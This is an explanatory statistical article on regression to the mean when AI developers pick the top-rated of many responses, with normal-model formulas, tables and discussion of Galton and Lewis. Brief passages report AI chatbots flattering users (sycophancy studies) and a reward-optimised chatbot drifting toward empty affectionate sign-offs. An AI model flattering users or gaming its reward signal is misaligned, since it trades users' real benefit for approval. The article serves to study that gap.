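# Regression to the mean among the highest-rated AI responses

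## Ratings, benefit and choosing the best of n responses

Regression to the mean is the tendency of cases that stand out on one measure to lie closer to the average on a second measure that only partly agrees with the first. It occurs when developers of AI assistants generate several responses and keep the one with the highest rating. Ratings are an imperfect measure of how much a response benefits the user, so the chosen response is on average less beneficial than expected from its rating.

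Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to leave a secure job for a better-paid one at a smaller firm. The system drafts 100 answers out of the user's sight. A second model predicts how much the user would like each draft, and the assistant delivers the one with the highest prediction. The user finds it clear and encouraging and clicks the thumbs-up. The user learns whether the advice was good only weeks later, after moving or staying and seeing how that went.

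*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with the same delay. In it, 2,302 people in the UK talked for 20 minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4o, most of them about their health, careers or relationships, and rated the conversation straight away. Two to three weeks later, the researchers measured their well-being again and asked whether they had followed the advice. About three quarters of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had. The trial shows that the delay matters because people act on the advice after they have rated it, though it did not involve choosing the best of several responses.

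### Rating, benefit and the reward model

The *rating* of a response is the approval it receives at the time, from a person or from a model that predicts people's approval. Its *benefit* is how much better off the user ends up because of it. A user may feel better three weeks later for reasons unrelated to the advice, which is why Luettgau and colleagues also had a comparison group chat about hobbies.

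In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured both ratings and benefit for simulated shoppers played by a language model. Each shopper asks a chatbot about three products and then buys one or none. The rating is a satisfaction score from 1 to 5. The benefit is 0 for a shopper who buys nothing and −1 for one whose purchase lacks the feature they needed. Otherwise, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a shopper who spends $1,000 when the cheapest suitable product cost $800 scores 0.8. If a shopper needs 8K resolution and buys a television because the chatbot wrongly said it had it, the rating can be 5 even though the benefit is −1.

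Few developers can wait to see whether a response benefits someone, or ask a person about every draft, so they use a *reward model*, which is trained on human preferences to take a prompt and a response and return a score. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual training method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Training then adjusts the scores until they predict those choices. The method assumes that the chance of preferring the first response is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the first response's score minus the second's, so the chance is 50% when the scores are equal and 73% when the first is one point higher. Adding ten points to every score would change none of these predictions. A reward score therefore has no natural zero, and developers must convert it to the scale of benefit before they can read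 it as an amount of benefit.

Some reward models learn from ordinary users instead. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained one on a million examples from the company's chatbot to predict whether a user would leave a "Love" reaction, which users do on roughly one message in a thousand. This model is close to the second model in the job example because its score estimates how likely the response is to please.

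### Where systems select by rating

*Best-of-n* means generating n responses to one prompt and delivering the one with the highest rating. In the job example, n is 100. In the formal version from *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026), the model draws all n responses independently from the same distribution. A larger n raises the expected top rating, with diminishing returns, and takes more computation.

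This selection happens at answer time and does not change the model. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) contrasts it with fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring responses more likely. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes a test of answer-time selection in which 113 reward models each ranked 16 completions per prompt, and the top-ranked completion counted as the answer.

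Developers also select responses when they filter training examples, before any user is involved. In rejection sampling, as described in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), they generate several completions for each training prompt, rank them with a reward model, and fine-tune on the best. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier family of chat models, the company ran rejection sampling only on its largest model and trained the smaller ones on that model's top-ranked responses. Han and colleagues chose the best of four responses inside their training loop. The next model then learns to imitate whatever raised the selected responses' ratings, whether or not it was useful.

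Training on preferences by reinforcement learning is a softer kind of selection. Liu and colleagues describe it as maximizing the expected reward score minus a penalty that grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of responses has moved from the original model's. The ideal solution eliminates no response. It multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that rises steeply with its score, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The preference for well-rated responses is mild under a heavy penalty but can become severe as the penalty is reduced.

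### Spread, correlation and a scatter plot

Ratings and benefits come in different units, and statisticians compare such quantities using the *standard deviation*, a measure of spread. For the benefits of the 100 drafts, it is calculated by squaring each draft's distance from the average, averaging the squares and taking the square root. A draft at +2 is two standard deviations above the average, whatever the original scale.

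Many quantities follow the *normal distribution*, the bell-shaped curve that tends to appear when many small independent influences add up. The statistician Francis Galton explained the regularity of human height this way in *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), where he counted more than a hundred bones, cartilages and other parts whose lengths make up a person's stature. In a normal distribution, about 68% of cases lie within one standard deviation of the average and about 95% within two. Only about one in 740 lies more than three standard deviations above the average.

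The *correlation*, written ρ, measures how closely two quantities go together. To calculate it, we express each draft's rating and benefit in standard deviations from their averages, multiply the two numbers, and average the products over all drafts. The result is 1 if the points fall exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no straight-line relation.

A chart can show each draft as a dot, with its rating along the bottom and its benefit up the side, both in standard deviations. If rating and benefit are jointly normal with a correlation of ρ = 0.8, the dots form an oval cloud that slopes upwards and is about three times as long as it is wide. Roughly 80 drafts in 100 are above average on both measures or below average on both. The other 20 are above average on one and below average on the other. A stronger correlation would make the oval narrower. Lewis explains in *Why the tails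 come apart* that a correlation below 1 means other things matter too. For example, height helps in basketball, but so do strength and agility.

### Galton's parents and children

Galton had the heights of 928 adult children and their 205 pairs of parents. He multiplied the women's heights by 1.08 to put them on the men's scale, then averaged each couple's heights to get a "mid-parent" height. The average height was 68¼ inches. He found that children deviated from this average by about two thirds as much as their mid-parents did, so parents three inches above it had children who were about two inches above it on average. The children of short parents were closer to the average in the same proportion.

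Galton's explanation was hereditary. A child inherits partly from remoter ancestors, who taken together are average, and this dilutes the parents' peculiarity as water dilutes wine. But he noticed that the table also works backwards. Start from an unusually tall man, and his mid-parents deviate from the average by only about a third as much as he does. Ancestral dilution can't account for that, since nobody inherits height from their children. (The two fractions differ because the average of two people varies less than a single person. In each group's own standard deviations, both come to about 0.47 on Galton's figures, which is the correlation.)

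Senn (2011), in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean*, stresses that the effect is statistical, not genetic, and illustrates it with simulated blood pressures. A thousand people each have their pressure taken twice, with no treatment in between, and the two readings have a correlation of just under 0.8. The population as a whole hardly changes, but if a doctor calls back only the 285 people with high first readings, their average is more than two points lower the second time. The doctor may well credit something that happened in the meantime, because the doctor never called back the people whose pressure rose and offset the drop.

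Selecting on one measure is enough to produce the effect if that measure correlates imperfectly with the second. Selection in the job example is far stricter than the doctor's, since it keeps only one draft in 100. The winning draft was rated above the other 99 partly because its advice was better and partly because of other things that raise ratings, but only the better advice makes it more beneficial to the user. This can happen without anyone deceiving the user and without any special defect in the draft.

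Despite regression to the mean, the top-rated draft should still help more, on average, than a draft picked at random, as long as average benefit rises in a straight line with rating. Similarly, tall parents have taller children, on average, than short parents do, and Galton warned his readers against concluding otherwise.

### Careless clicks and shared tastes

Ratings depend partly on accident. An annotator in a hurry may click the wrong button, and a tired one may mark everything down. Liu and colleagues note that annotators differ in attention and consistency, and that some statistical models include a reliability number for each annotator, which multiplies the difference in scores between two responses. An annotator with a reliability of 1 prefers a response with a one-point lead 73% of the time, while one with a reliability of 0.2 prefers it only 55% of the time. Error that varies from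 one rater or occasion to the next is called *rater noise*. Averaging reduces it, so the mean of 25 independent ratings has a fifth as much noise as a single rating.

Suppose instead that nearly everyone likes answers that sound confident. A draft that flatly recommends taking the job will beat one that begins with questions about the firm's finances, even where the second is wiser. Asking 25 more people won't help, because they share the same taste, and averaging their ratings only measures it more exactly. This is *stable error*, the part of the error that raters have in common. One person's lasting quirk falls between the two kinds of error. It averages out across many users, but not in an assistant that adapts to that person alone.

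A reward model trained on many clicks can average out the careless ones, but it still learns the tastes that users share. Han and colleagues concluded that their Love score, used alone, would mainly capture positive tone. When they optimised for it too strongly, the chatbot began ending conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

The best-documented shared taste is for agreement and flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to keep using the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions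 and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's responses higher in quality and trusted it more, but became less willing to repair the personal conflict they were discussing. Their willingness is a measure of what they intended to do, not of what happened weeks later.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave each participant one of four versions of the same chatbot. When a simulated user kept pressing a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy before agreement was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the chatbot without special instructions and 8.7% for the most flattering version. But participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. Extra flattery did not detectably improve ratings over the ordinary chatbot, and the emails people wrote with each version's help did not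 differ detectably in quality. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people commonly dislike being contradicted than that agreeing with them harms them.

### Gain, forgone benefit and disappointment

Suppose the average of the 100 drafts would give the user 50 points of benefit, and the most helpful draft would give 80. The highest-rated draft would give 70, although its rating, converted to the same scale, was 78.

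Choosing by rating has gained the user 20 points over a random draft. It has also left 10 points on the table, because a more helpful draft was in the pile, and it has delivered 8 points less than the rating promised. Write R for rating and B for benefit, with both on benefit's scale, let w be the top-rated draft, and let E stand for the average over many such sets of drafts:

- *Gain* = E[B of w] − E[B of a random draft]
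- *Forgone benefit* = E[largest B among the n drafts] − E[B of w]
- *Disappointment* = E[R of w − B of w]

These are easy to confuse, and a remedy for one may not work on the others. If the developer took 8 points off every predicted rating, the disappointment in the example would vanish, but the same draft would still be chosen and the user would be no better off. A reward model that ranked the drafts more accurately could lead to a different choice, and so change the gain and the forgone benefit as well. A large disappointment can also accompany a large gain, because the chosen draft can fall well short of its predicted rating and still be much better than the one the user would otherwise have received.

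If ratings matched benefit perfectly, the forgone benefit and the disappointment would both be zero. The question is how large all three quantities are when ρ is between 0.7 and 0.9, where ratings are a good but imperfect guide to benefit.

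## How much benefit to expect from the top-rated response

The sizes of these three quantities depend on the number of drafts, n, the correlation, ρ, and the shape of the cloud of dots. The easiest shape to calculate with is the oval of the jointly normal case. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give some reason to start with that case. They had reward models choose among up to 8,192 responses per prompt and concluded that the task resembles picking from a series of independent normal draws using imperfect preference data.

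### Expected benefit at a given rating

Let Z be a draft's rating and B its benefit, each in standard deviations from its average over all the drafts the model might write. When the two are jointly normal, benefit splits into a part that the rating predicts and a part that it doesn't:

B = ρZ + √(1 − ρ²) × U

U is a standard normal variable, independent of Z, that represents everything that affects the user's outcome but not the rating. In the job example, one draft might mention a notice period that turns out to matter a great deal but doesn't make anyone like the draft more.

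The two multipliers follow from the definitions. They make the average product of Z and B over all drafts equal ρ, the correlation between them. They also give B a variance of ρ² + (1 − ρ²) = 1, as required because B is measured in its own standard deviations.

Among drafts with a rating of a, U averages zero because the rating gives no information about U, so their average benefit is ρa. Their benefits vary around that average with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). When ρ is 0.8, drafts with a rating of 2 have an average benefit of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.6. About 95% of them have a benefit between 0.4 and 2.8. About a quarter have a benefit above their rating of 2, because regression to the mean applies to the average of these drafts and not to each one.

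The leftover spread shrinks slowly as the correlation improves, from 0.71 at ρ = 0.7 to 0.44 at ρ = 0.9. *Best-Arm Identification with Generative Proxy* (2026) has the same leftover variance, 1 − ρ², in its simulation of true rewards and a cheaper substitute measure. The experimenters set the correlation between the two.

The ρ in these formulas describes the drafts before any selection. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) likewise defines it over the original model's behaviour before optimisation. A developer can estimate it by measuring both quantities in a sample of that behaviour.

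### How high the winning rating is

The next step is to find the rating of the winner. Its average, in standard deviations, is the expected maximum m_n of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For the winner to have a rating of x, one of the n drafts must land at x and the other n − 1 must land below it. Weighting each x by the chance of this gives

m_n = n × ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

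where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the proportion of draws below x. Gwern, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, notes that no exact formula exists for the answer, so in practice a computer evaluates the integral numerically. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, does this in a few lines of Python. He calculates the average distance between the lowest and the highest of n draws, which is twice m_n because the bell curve is symmetrical. His figure for 100 draws is 5.015, so m_n is about 2.51. Halving his other figures gives 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty.

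*Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) proposes a formula that can be worked out on a pocket calculator, (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, for any n from 2 to 100 million. It gives 1.77 for 16 drafts, 2.50 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

### Gain and forgone benefit

The winner's rating averages m_n. Its U still averages zero, because the winner was chosen by rating alone and U is independent of the ratings. The winner's expected benefit is therefore ρ·m_n. A random draft's expected benefit is zero on this scale, so ρ·m_n is also the expected gain from choosing the winner over a random draft.

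The best draft's benefit is the largest of n standard normal values, which averages m_n. The top-rated draft's benefit averages ρ·m_n, so choosing by rating loses (1 − ρ)·m_n on average. It therefore achieves a share ρ of the gain that perfect ratings would have brought.

The table gives the gain, with the forgone benefit in brackets, both in standard deviations of benefit. The figures are calculated from these two formulas, not measured in an experiment.

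| Drafts (n) | m_n | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.24 (0.53) | 1.41 (0.35) | 1.59 (0.18) |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 (0.75) | 2.01 (0.50) | 2.26 (0.25) |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.27 (0.97) | 2.59 (0.65) | 2.92 (0.32) |

Even at ρ = 0.7, picking the top-rated of 100 drafts brings a large gain. A response with the expected benefit, 1.76 standard deviations above average, would be better than about 96 of 100 drafts. At ρ = 0.8 it would be better than about 98, and at ρ = 0.9 about 99.

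Picking by imperfect ratings is like picking the truly best response from a smaller set of drafts. With ρ = 0.7, the top-rated of 100 drafts helps the user about as much as the truly best of 16. The equivalent number is about 28 with ρ = 0.8 and 51 with ρ = 0.9. A developer can make up for weak ratings by generating more drafts, but it can take many more. In the table, 1,000 drafts at ρ = 0.7 give nearly the same gain as 100 drafts at ρ = 0.9, so the less accurate reward model needs almost ten times as many.

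These are averages over many prompts, and individual winners vary. The top rating of 100 drafts has a standard deviation of about 0.43, according to a second formula from Balakrishnan and colleagues, and U adds variation. At ρ = 0.8, the winner's benefit has a standard deviation of about 0.69 around its average of 2.01. By numerical calculation, the winner's benefit falls below that of an average draft less than once in 500 prompts at ρ = 0.8 and about once in 100 at ρ = 0.7.

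### Ratings in the same units as benefit

The gap between the winning rating and the benefit delivered needs one more ingredient, because it depends on how people read a rating as an amount of benefit. Suppose the developer asks raters how many dollars better off each draft would leave the user. The ratings and the benefits are now both in dollars, and a simple model for the rating R is

R = B + error

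where the error averages zero and is independent of the benefit. Keep the standard deviation of benefit as the unit, and let v be the variance of the error. The variance of the ratings is then 1 + v, and their correlation with benefit is ρ = 1/√(1 + v). Squaring this gives ρ² = 1/(1 + v), which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences in benefit. For ρ = 0.8, v is 0.56, so the errors have a standard deviation of 0.75 and the ratings have one of 1.25.

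Ratings on this scale are 1/ρ times as spread out as benefits because they include rating errors as well as all the variation in benefit. The top rating is therefore m_n/ρ above the average rating.

The slope of the line that best predicts benefit from rating is the covariance of the two (the average product of their distances from their averages) divided by the variance of the ratings. Since the error is unrelated to benefit, the covariance equals the variance of benefit, which is 1, so the slope is 1/(1 + v), or ρ². On average, each dollar of rating above the average corresponds to ρ² dollars of extra benefit. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use the same fraction in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and describe the selection effort as divided between benefit and noise in proportion to their variances.

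Multiplying the top rating by the slope gives ρ² × m_n/ρ = ρ·m_n, the same expected benefit as before. The disappointment is m_n/ρ − ρ·m_n. For 100 drafts, the arithmetic comes out as follows, again in standard deviations of benefit above the average draft (differences of 0.01 are due to rounding):

| ρ | Top rating | Benefit delivered | Disappointment | Share of the apparent gain that is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
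| 0.7 | 3.58 | 1.76 | 1.83 | 49% |
| 0.8 | 3.13 | 2.01 | 1.13 | 64% |
| 0.9 | 2.79 | 2.26 | 0.53 | 81% |

Larger errors spread the ratings out, which raises the top rating, but they lower the actual benefit of the response that receives it. A developer who compared two reward models by the predicted benefit of their chosen responses could therefore easily prefer the less accurate one.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) derive the formula for forgone benefit by this second route in *From Curiosity to Caution*. In their mathematical model, the reward model scores the relevant features correctly but also responds to irrelevant ones. They prove that the chosen response falls short of the best one by (1 − 1/√(1 + v))·m_n standard deviations of true reward. Since 1/√(1 + v) is ρ, this is the (1 − ρ)·m_n in the first table. They present the setting as a simplified abstraction, not a realistic model of language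 or reward models.

### Why one scale gives ρ and the other ρ²

The two calculations agree about the benefit that the user receives. They disagree about what the rating promised.

With 100 drafts and a correlation of ρ = 0.8 between rating and benefit, the top-rated draft's rating is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean rating. Its benefit is on average 2.01 standard deviations above the mean benefit, which is 80% of what someone would expect if they read 2.51 as standard deviations of benefit. The shortfall is larger if the ratings are in dollars and taken at face value, because one standard deviation of rating then equals 1.25 standard deviations of benefit. The draft appears to be 3.13 standard deviations of benefit above average, and 2.01 is only 64% of that. This 64% is ρ², with one factor of ρ coming from the imperfect correlation and the other from the extra spread that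 errors give to the ratings.

Which figure to use depends on what the developer wants to know. To decide whether best-of-100 is worth its computing cost, the developer needs the gain, ρ·m_n, which is a share ρ of the gain available with perfect ratings. Neither figure requires deciding what a rating point is worth. But if the developer plans to tell users that the chosen advice should leave them $3,000 better off than typical advice, the expected benefit is ρ² times that amount, provided the $3,000 comes from raw ratings with independent errors. At ρ = 0.7, that is about $1,470.

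For reward scores, the share depends on how the developer converts them to the scale of benefit. If the developer rescales the scores to have the same spread as benefit, the share is ρ. A developer who has past cases with known outcomes could instead use them to fit the line that predicts benefit from score. In the normal model, predictions from that line are right on average even for the top-rated response, because the line already includes the shrinkage.

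The standardised scale also makes it easy to confuse disappointment with forgone benefit. If people read ratings in standard deviations as benefits in standard deviations, both quantities equal (1 − ρ)·m_n, which is 0.50 for 100 drafts at ρ = 0.8. This happens only because the highest of n ratings and the highest of n benefits have the same average when each is measured in its own standard deviations. In dollars, the forgone benefit is still 0.50, but the disappointment is 1.13.

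Multiplying these results by the standard deviation of benefit and adding the average converts them to points, as Gwern does for any normal distribution. Suppose the average draft of the job advice gives 50 points of benefit, with a standard deviation of 10, and ρ is again 0.8. The top-rated of 100 drafts then has an average rating of about 81 and an average benefit of about 70, while the truly best draft would give about 75. The gain is 20 points, the forgone benefit is 5 and the disappointment is 11.

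### What more drafts add

In the normal model, ρ and ρ² don't depend on the number of drafts, n, so the winner of 1,000 drafts loses the same fraction of its apparent advantage as the winner of 16. The absolute loss is larger because the apparent advantage is larger. At ρ = 0.8, with ratings in the same units as benefit, the winner's benefit falls short of its rating by an average of 0.79 standard deviations for 16 drafts, 1.13 for 100 and 1.46 for 1,000. The forgone benefit, which is the gap between the winner and the draft with the most benefit, rises in the same proportion, from 0.35 to 0.50 to 0.65.

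All of these quantities are multiples of m_n, which grows roughly as √(2 ln n). The share of a normal distribution above a high value x shrinks about as fast as e^(−x²/2), and the highest of n draws should be near the value that only about one draw in n exceeds. Setting e^(−x²/2) equal to 1/n and solving for x gives √(2 ln n). Yu and colleagues note that this is an upper limit on m_n and that the gap closes as n grows. The gap closes slowly, since the limit is 2.35 for 16 drafts, 3.03 for 100 and 3.72 for 1,000, where it is still about 15% too high. The formula approximates the shape of the curve well, but the values in the table are more accurate.

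The square root and the logarithm together cause severe diminishing returns. Going from 100 to 1,000 drafts takes ten times the computation and adds 0.73 to m_n. At ρ = 0.8, the user's benefit rises by 0.59 standard deviations while the winning rating rises by 0.92, so a developer who watches only the ratings will overestimate the improvement.

Gains also grow slowly for methods other than best-of-n. Aouad and colleagues prove a limit on the gain from any method that shifts the distribution of responses, as long as true reward is normally distributed under the original model. If the shifted distribution has KL divergence K from the original model, the gain in standard deviations is at most K/t + t/2 for every positive number t. This limit is tightest when t = √(2K), where it equals √(2K).

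Best-of-n has a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for 100 drafts, so the ceiling is 2.69. Perfect ratings would achieve 2.51. A training method with the same KL divergence could do only slightly better than that, and most of the possible improvement at n = 100 would come from more accurate ratings.

As long as ρ is positive, ρ·m_n rises with every additional draft. Even at ρ = 0.1, the top-rated of 100 drafts is on average a quarter of a standard deviation better than a random one, and the top-rated of 1,000 is better still. In the normal model, therefore, regression to the mean makes the ratings exaggerate the gain from choosing among more drafts, but it cannot by itself make true quality fall. Experiments in which true quality falls at large n must involve something else, such as errors that are not normal.

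The result also makes the idealised assumption that ρ stays the same however far the selection goes. Aouad and colleagues prove a second limit, which depends on the amount of preference data and not on the number of drafts. With M comparisons to learn from, no selection method can gain more than √(2 ln(1 + 2pM)) standard deviations, where p is the proportion of all possible responses that would suit a given prompt. Their model assumes that a reward model has no information about responses outside its comparisons, so the limit may be too strict for one that generalises well. But it is a reason to be cautious about extending the table to a million drafts.

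### Whether top-rated responses are far less beneficial than they look

The model's support for this claim is mixed. The percentages below show how much of the winning draft's apparent advantage over an average draft fails to materialise. They apply to any set of two or more drafts.

| ρ | Ratings in benefit's own units | Ratings and benefit both standardised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 51% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 36% | 20% |
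| 0.9 | 19% | 10% |

"Far less" is fair at ρ = 0.7 if people take raw ratings at face value, because slightly more than half of the apparent advantage is not real. It is a poor description at ρ = 0.9 on the standardised scale, where the user gets nine tenths of the advantage. At ρ = 0.8 the loss is between a fifth and somewhat more than a third, which seems too large to ignore but does not make the rating worthless.

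All of these percentages concern the advantage over an average draft, so they don't measure a response's total benefit. In the example with an average of 50 points and a standard deviation of 10, the winner of 100 drafts at ρ = 0.7 has a rating of about 86 and a true benefit of about 68. Its advantage is half what the rating suggested, but its total benefit is only about a fifth lower than the rating. At ρ = 0.9, the total is 7% lower. The shortfall is proportionally much larger where typical advice is useless or harmful. If the average draft left users 10 points worse off, the winner at ρ = 0.7 would have a rating of about 26 and a true benefit of about 8, though users would still be much better off with it than with a random draft.

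The calculation also assumes that ratings are right on average across all drafts, but people may well be too generous to everything an assistant writes. If every rating were 5 points too high, the disappointment would be 5 points larger for every draft, but the gain from choosing the winner would stay the same.

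## Why the top-rated response is seldom the most beneficial

With 100 drafts and a correlation of ρ = 0.8, the top-rated draft's benefit is on average half a standard deviation below that of the best draft. A developer can't tell from this average how often the top-rated draft also ranks first in benefit. Gregory Lewis discussed the general form of this question in *Why the tails come apart*, an essay posted on the discussion site LessWrong in August 2014. The tails of a distribution are its extreme ends.

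Lewis had noticed that the people who score highest on a good predictor of success are seldom the most successful. Height helps in basketball, and the average NBA player is about 6 feet 7 inches tall, but many thousands of taller American men don't play in the NBA. The tennis players with the fastest recorded serves weren't the best players of their time. The highest earners tend to be clever, but their intelligence is less exceptional than their income.

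One explanation is that too much of a good thing does harm. Very tall players may lose agility, for example, and players who work only on their serve may neglect the rest of their game. Lewis guessed that such trade-offs are common, but he thought it would be odd if one explained every case, including why the smartest parents don't have the smartest children. He looked for a reason that would apply even if more of a good thing were always better.

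### The point furthest right and the highest point

When two measures have a correlation below 1, the dots on their scatter plot form an oval with rounded ends, so the point furthest to the right is usually not the highest.

In the normal model with ρ = 0.7, the oval that extends to a rating of 2.5 standard deviations above average reaches that rating at a benefit of 1.75 standard deviations above average. Its highest point has a benefit of 2.5 and a rating of only 1.75. The two points coincide only when ρ is 1 and the oval collapses into a line.

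Lewis also gave a toy model in which wealth is the sum of two independent, equally weighted traits, intelligence and conscientiousness. Intelligence then has a correlation of 0.71 with wealth. If ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, Lewis estimated that around 500 would be three above (the normal curve gives about 430). The most conscientious of ten people is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the most conscientious of 500 is 3.0 above. Adding the two traits gives 5.5 for the richest person in the smaller, more intelligent group and 6.0 for the richest in the larger group. The smaller group is still richer on average, but the single richest person probably comes from the larger one.

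A reader of the essay made the same point with basketball teams. He compared the best ten players among the 1,000 tallest young American adults with the best ten among the next 100,000. The first group is about four inches taller on average, but the second is a hundred times larger. He estimated that the two teams would be about equally good.

When best-of-n is run with 100 drafts, only one is top-rated. The other 99 have lower ratings, but each has its own chance of containing something useful that ratings don't reflect, such as the warning about a notice period.

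### What readers corrected

Some comments under Lewis's essay correct its numbers. He wrote that with an R-square of 0.5, someone four standard deviations above average on the predictor should be two above on the outcome. But the right multiplier is the correlation, and R-square is the correlation squared. An R-square of 0.5 means a correlation of 0.71, so the expected outcome is 2.8 standard deviations above average.

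Another reader objected to a diagram that showed predictions along a 45-degree diagonal. The best prediction follows the line through the oval's leftmost and rightmost points, because that line passes through the middle of the dots at every rating. When both axes are measured in standard deviations, the line's slope is the correlation, ρ.

Lewis added a footnote about the oval in response to two further comments. The oval is a contour that joins points of equal density, and some dots fall outside it. It also depends on an assumption about how the two measures are distributed together, such as joint normality.

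That assumption matters. One reader simulated a predictor with a Cauchy distribution, which has extremely heavy tails, and added normal noise to get the outcome. The largest predictor value then matched the largest outcome very reliably. Lewis ran the code and found that the dots lay almost on a straight line, because the extreme values were much larger than the noise. By the same logic, if a few drafts were enormously more helpful than the rest and rating errors were modest, the top-rated draft would usually be the best one. Heavy-tailed rating errors would make that less likely.

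### How often the top-rated draft is the best

The case of two drafts has an exact answer, which Gwern gives in an appendix. The higher-rated draft is also the more beneficial with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

This is 75% at ρ = 0.7, 80% at ρ = 0.8 and 86% at ρ = 0.9.

The formula comes from the differences between the two drafts in rating and in benefit, each taken as the first draft's value minus the second's. The ratings put the drafts in the right order when these two differences have the same sign. As before, the difference in benefit is ρ times the difference in rating plus √(1 − ρ²) times the difference in U, the part of benefit that ratings miss. On a plot with the difference in rating along one axis and the difference in U along the other, the cloud of possible pairs is round, so every direction from the centre is equally likely.

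One straight line through the centre separates positive from negative rating differences, and another separates positive from negative benefit differences. The cosine of the angle between the lines is ρ. The higher-rated response is the less beneficial one in the two opposite wedges that this angle spans. At ρ = 0.8, the angle is 36.9 degrees and the wedges take up 20.5% of the circle.

With more drafts, no simple formula gives the chance that the top-rated one is also the most beneficial. Gwern estimated by simulation that for the same case to come first on both measures half the time, the correlation between them must be about 0.70 for 6 cases, 0.80 for 12, 0.83 for 16 and 0.91 for 100. If a reward model's ratings have a correlation of 0.7 with benefit, the top-rated of six drafts has only about an even chance of being the most beneficial.

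In the normal model, the numerically calculated chance that the top-rated of 100 drafts is also the most beneficial is about 22% for ρ = 0.7, 32% for ρ = 0.8 and just under half for ρ = 0.9. "Seldom" is therefore fair when ρ is near 0.7 but too strong when it is near 0.9.

### The overlap between the top 1% by rating and by benefit

A developer may not need the single best draft. It might be enough that a draft in the top 1% by rating is also in the top 1% by benefit. The table shows how often that happens in the normal model for this cut-off and three others, calculated by numerical integration.

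| Cut-off on both measures | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 47% | 56% | 69% |
| Top 1% | 27% | 38% | 54% |
| Top 0.1% | 16% | 26% | 44% |
| Top one in a million | 4% | 10% | 26% |

The share falls as the cut-off rises because a draft that only just passes it on rating needs a higher U to pass it on benefit. The cut-off for the top 1% is 2.33 standard deviations above average. At ρ = 0.7, a draft with exactly that rating has an expected benefit of 1.63. Its benefit reaches 2.33 only if U is almost one standard deviation above average, which has a 16% chance. For the top one in a million, the cut-off is 4.75 and U must be two standard deviations above average, which has a chance of about 2%. Most drafts that pass a high cut-off pass it only narrowly, so their chances are close to these.

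As the cut-off rises, the share approaches zero for any correlation below 1. Statisticians call the limit of this share the upper tail dependence coefficient, which *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* defines as the probability that large events occur together. The result for the normal distribution comes from *Bivariate extreme statistics, I* (Sibuya, 1960), which gives the general condition under which the largest values of two measures become independent in the limit. *Asymptotic Independence of Bivariate Extremes* (Mardia, 1964) extends the condition to the smallest values.

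Very high ratings still carry information about benefit. Kiriliouk, Segers and Warchoł (2014), in *Nonparametric estimation of extremal dependence*, note that the classical theory treats every pair of normal variables with a correlation below 1 as if they were independent in the extremes, and they call this clearly inadequate. The bottom row of the table shows why. If ratings and benefit were unrelated, a draft in the top millionth by rating would have a one-in-a-million chance of also being in the top millionth by benefit. At ρ = 0.7, its chance is about 4%, tens of thousands of times higher.

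The same caution applies to Gwern's statement that the chance of one case coming first on both measures approaches 1/n, the chance under pure luck. In the normal model, both chances approach zero as n grows, but the actual chance falls much more slowly than 1/n, so the ratio between them keeps growing. With 100 drafts and ρ = 0.7, the actual chance is already about 22 times as high.

### Distributions whose tails stay together

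The oval shape alone doesn't force the overlap to zero. The two-variable Student's t distribution has the same oval contours as the normal but puts more cases far from the centre. *Investigating Extreme Dependences* reports that the t distribution's tail dependence is above zero for every correlation above −1. With four degrees of freedom, which gives quite heavy tails, the overlap levels off at about 39% for ρ = 0.7 and 63% for ρ = 0.9. The point furthest right still isn't the highest point of the oval, but a draft with an extreme rating has a substantial chance of having an extreme benefit.

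The difference comes from how far cases can fall from the centre. A distribution with oval contours can be built by choosing a random direction and then a random distance. *Intermediate Tail Dependence* (2012) cites a proof by Schmidt that the two measures are tail dependent whenever the chance of a very large distance falls roughly as a power of the distance. In a normal distribution, that chance falls much faster. A single large distance makes both measures extreme at once, so an extreme value on the second depends less on separate chance.

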